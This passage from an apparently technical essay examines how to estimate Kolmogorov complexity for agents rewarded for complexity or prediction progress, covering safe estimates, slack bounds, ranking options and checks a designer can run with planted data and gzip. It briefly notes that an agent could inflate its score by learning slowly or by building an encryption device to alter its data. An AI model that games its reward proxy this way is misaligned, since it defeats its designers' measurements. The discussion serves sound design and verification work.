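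If this estimate is too high by at least k bits for some x, then m(x) is at most 2^(−k) × 2^(−K(x)). By the Kraft inequality, the values of 2^(−K(x)) for all strings add up to at most 1, so the total probability of all such strings under m is at most 2^(−k). A particular source in the class, with weight w in the mixture, can make any set of strings at most 1/w times as likely as m does. For that source,

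probability of k or more bits of slack ≤ 2^(−k) / w.

With a weight of 2^(−20), the probability of 50 bits of slack is at most 2^(−30), or about one in a billion.

The slides *A safe & computable approximation to Kolmogorov complexity* point out that using the length of the shortest program in the class isn't safe, though it seems simpler. Suppose a machine reads 100 bits and prints a row of zeros for every input except one. The row of zeros is a simple string, and the machine nearly always prints it, yet every program for it on this machine is 100 bits long. Adding up the probabilities of all these programs correctly gives the string a low complexity, because the total is almost 1.

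The estimate is computable only if the model class is complete, meaning that its machines' output probabilities add up to 1. A program can then keep running inputs until the remaining probability is too small to change the estimate by more than a chosen number of bits. If some machines could run forever, the program couldn't determine when to stop.

The calculation can still be far too long to carry out. A class could include a machine that reads a 256-bit key and prints the matching cipher stream, but adding up its outputs might mean trying 2^256 keys. Vitányi also notes that the analysis has not produced concrete model classes. To apply it to a robot's camera images, a designer would first have to find a class that contains the source of those images.

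Vitányi's argument for using ordinary compressors informally assumes, like the earlier explanation for clustering by compression, that a good compressor finds most of the regularities in natural data. If so, K is not much smaller than the compressed length. This is plausible for text or genomes, but it depends heavily on the compressor, since gzip's output for Wikipedia is nearly three times as long as the best known. The assumption also doesn't cover encrypted files or the output of random number generators, which are common on any computer.

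In *Occam's data-compressor*, Sterkenburg argues that a universal predictor's assumptions about the world lie in the choice of hypothesis class, and he questions whether these predictors really prefer simplicity. He supports this with a theorem that feeding the universal machine random bits from almost any computable source yields the same set of predictors as feeding it fair coin flips.

### What survives when the agent chooses the data

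An agent can choose among strings that a source has already produced, or it can change the source. Choosing does little harm to a safe estimate. The probability that at least one of N strings has k bits of slack is at most N times the limit for a single string, so with a million strings, the slack at the same level of risk grows by only 20 bits. In the earlier bell-curve example, choosing the longest of a million codes gave nearly 500 bits more slack than the average.

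*Extending Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) also proves the earlier result that at least one of 2^n estimates is almost surely off by about n/2 bits, so no estimator can avoid this growth entirely. But for a million strings, n/2 is only about 10 bits.

Changing the source can do much more harm. If an agent builds Yudkowsky's encryption device, its data come from a source that the model class may not include, and they contain a regularity that ordinary compressors can't find. Even a source within the class may have a tiny weight w, because the agent's policy is part of the source that produces its history. If describing the policy takes a million bits, w could be about 2^(−1,000,000), and the guarantee would allow a million bits of slack.

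One of Bauwens and Kuznetsov's results holds however the inputs are chosen. Their example is a predictor that sees a film and then says whether it is in black and white. The rule for labelling films is simple, even though the films themselves are complicated. For a rule with a k-bit program that runs within a fixed computable time limit, they prove that M's total squared error on the labels is at most a constant times k³ log⁴ k. M would therefore make only finitely many large errors, even if an agent picked the most confusing inputs possible.

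If the errors are not squared, their sum can grow without limit, even for a rule that labels everything 0. Bauwens and Kuznetsov report that the sum stays bounded if the predictor takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. That suggests an agent's predictor should treat actions as given and predict only observations. But M is uncomputable, so none of these results guarantees anything about a neural network.

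### Only the ranking has to be right

An agent that compares options only needs to rank them correctly by complexity, not know their exact complexities. Suppose two options have code lengths of 900 and 700 bits.

| Slack of first option | Slack of second option | True complexities | Is the order right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 750 and 700 | yes |
| 300 | 0 | 600 and 700 | no |
| 300 | 300 | 600 and 400 | yes |

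Suppose the first option has a 900-bit code and the second a 700-bit code, and let slack be the number of bits by which a code exceeds the option's complexity. If the first option has at most 150 bits of slack, its complexity is at least 750 bits. The second option's complexity can't exceed 700 bits, so the code lengths give the right order no matter how much slack the second has. If the first option has 300 bits of slack, the order depends on the second option's slack. In general, the order is guaranteed to be right if the slack of the option with the longer code is smaller than the gap between the two code lengths. Even a million bits of slack would preserve the order if every option had exactly the same amount.

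Objectives such as interactivity need a larger gap, because their estimates can be too low as well as too high. If every code length exceeds the true complexity by at most S bits, a gap larger than S guarantees that two complexities are ranked correctly. For two differences of complexities, the gap has to be larger than 2S.

More options make it harder to identify the best one. In the bell-curve example, the longest code is on average about 30 bits longer than the second longest with 1,000 candidates, but only about 20 bits longer with a million. The slack of the longest code also grows as candidates are added. The loss from a mistake may be small, though. An agent that picks the longest code loses at most that code's slack in bits of true complexity. In the second row of the table, the agent loses 100 bits by choosing an option with 300 bits of slack.

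No algorithm can compute a useful upper bound on the slack, L(x) − K(x), from the data alone. Subtracting such a bound from L(x) would give a computable lower bound on K(x), which could never exceed some constant. There is also a limit on the lower bounds that can be proved, which Finzi and colleagues estimate at a few thousand bits. If that estimate is right, a proof about the complexity of a 900-bit option may be possible, but we could not prove that an hour of video has a complexity of a billion bits.

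A limit on slack therefore requires an assumption about the source. If a safe estimate gives the two code lengths above and the source has a weight of 2^(−20), the probability that the first option has 200 or more bits of slack is at most 2^(−180). The order is then practically certain, as long as the source is in the model class.

### Checks that can expose a bad proxy

A designer can still test an assumed upper limit on slack by planting data with a known short generator among the agent's options, such as digits of pi or a cipher stream whose key only the designer has. The code length minus the length of the known program is a lower limit on the slack. The designer can also plant coin flips from a physical source, whose complexity is almost certainly close to their length. If their score is far below that length, the score must be leaving something out, such as the description of a predictor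 that memorised them. A proxy that passes both tests could still fail on a kind of generator that nobody planted.

The designer can also rescore the agent's top-ranked options with a stronger predictor. Suppose this shortens the 900-bit code to 650 bits and leaves the 700-bit code unchanged. The first option must have had at least 250 bits of slack, so an assumed limit of 150 bits was wrong. The new order could be wrong too, because the second option may have a shorter code that neither predictor has found. Agreement between the predictors is weak evidence that the order is right, since neither could detect a cipher without the key. The comparison also has to treat both predictors' descriptions the same way, or the stronger predictor could score better just by memorising the data.

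Training faults are easier to catch with a predictor that the agent doesn't train, such as gzip. In the earlier two-state example, the agent saw only zeros while its squared TD error rose to about 3 million. Gzip would compress those zeros to almost nothing, which would show that the error came from the training, not the data. It would also expose a predictor that had lost plasticity and could no longer learn a simple repetition. This check becomes less useful if the designer keeps only the agents that pass it, because that selects for data on which both predictors are wrong.

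No combination of these checks can certify that a long string is complex, because that would require a useful lower bound on K.

### Exact complexity or what an agent can learn?

Some researchers think exact K is the wrong goal for an agent with limited computing power, although a disagreement between a proxy and exact K is usually interpreted as an error in the proxy.

The best argument for exact K is that it doesn't depend on who is measuring. Grünwald and Vitányi, writing about information in general, call it an objective attribute of the object, apart from the constant that depends on the choice of machine. An agent can't raise the K of the digits of pi by keeping its predictor weak, but under compression progress it gets more reward the later it discovers the pattern. Exact K also gives competing estimates a common target. If two laboratories get different code lengths for the same long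 recording, both can look for shorter codes, and each one they find improves the upper bound on the same number.

Grünwald and Vitányi add that versions of K that limit computing resources lack some of its elegant properties. For example, under K, the complexity of the past and future together minus the complexity of the past equals the complexity of the future given the past, up to a logarithmic term. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this rule generally fails for their time-bounded entropy. Two versions of a past-future objective that are nearly equivalent under K can therefore differ greatly when computing time is limited.

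The argument against exact K as the target is that it gives an agent almost no credit for anything the agent could work out by computation. Applying a function f to a string x can raise its complexity by no more than K(f) plus a constant, however long the calculation takes. Finzi and colleagues point out that, by this measure, mathematicians learn almost nothing when they derive theorems from axioms, and AlphaZero learned almost nothing from playing against itself. They conclude that information depends on the observer and its computing resources.

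The problem is especially serious in simulators, where a short program and a seed may determine everything, as in Lewandowski and colleagues' experiment. A drifting wave, a screen of static and a game of chess would then all have nearly the same low K, while a limited predictor's errors on them would be very different. Since most agents train in simulators, I think this is the stronger argument against exact K as the target in practice.

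Supporters of prediction error still have to say which predictor's error to use. If they use the agent's own predictor, the agent can raise its score by learning slowly, and scores from different agents aren't comparable. If they use a fixed outside predictor, the agent can't influence it, but as the agent improves, the score may no longer reflect what the agent still has to learn.

Finzi and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining epiplexity over all programs that run within a time limit, rather than for a particular network. Their measurements still depend on the network and, as the experiment with Rule 54 showed, on the time limit. A designer could measure the same options with several predictors and time limits and rely only on the rankings that stay the same. An agent whose computing power grows would also need a rule for when to raise the limit, because raising it can change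 the score of everything the agent has already seen.
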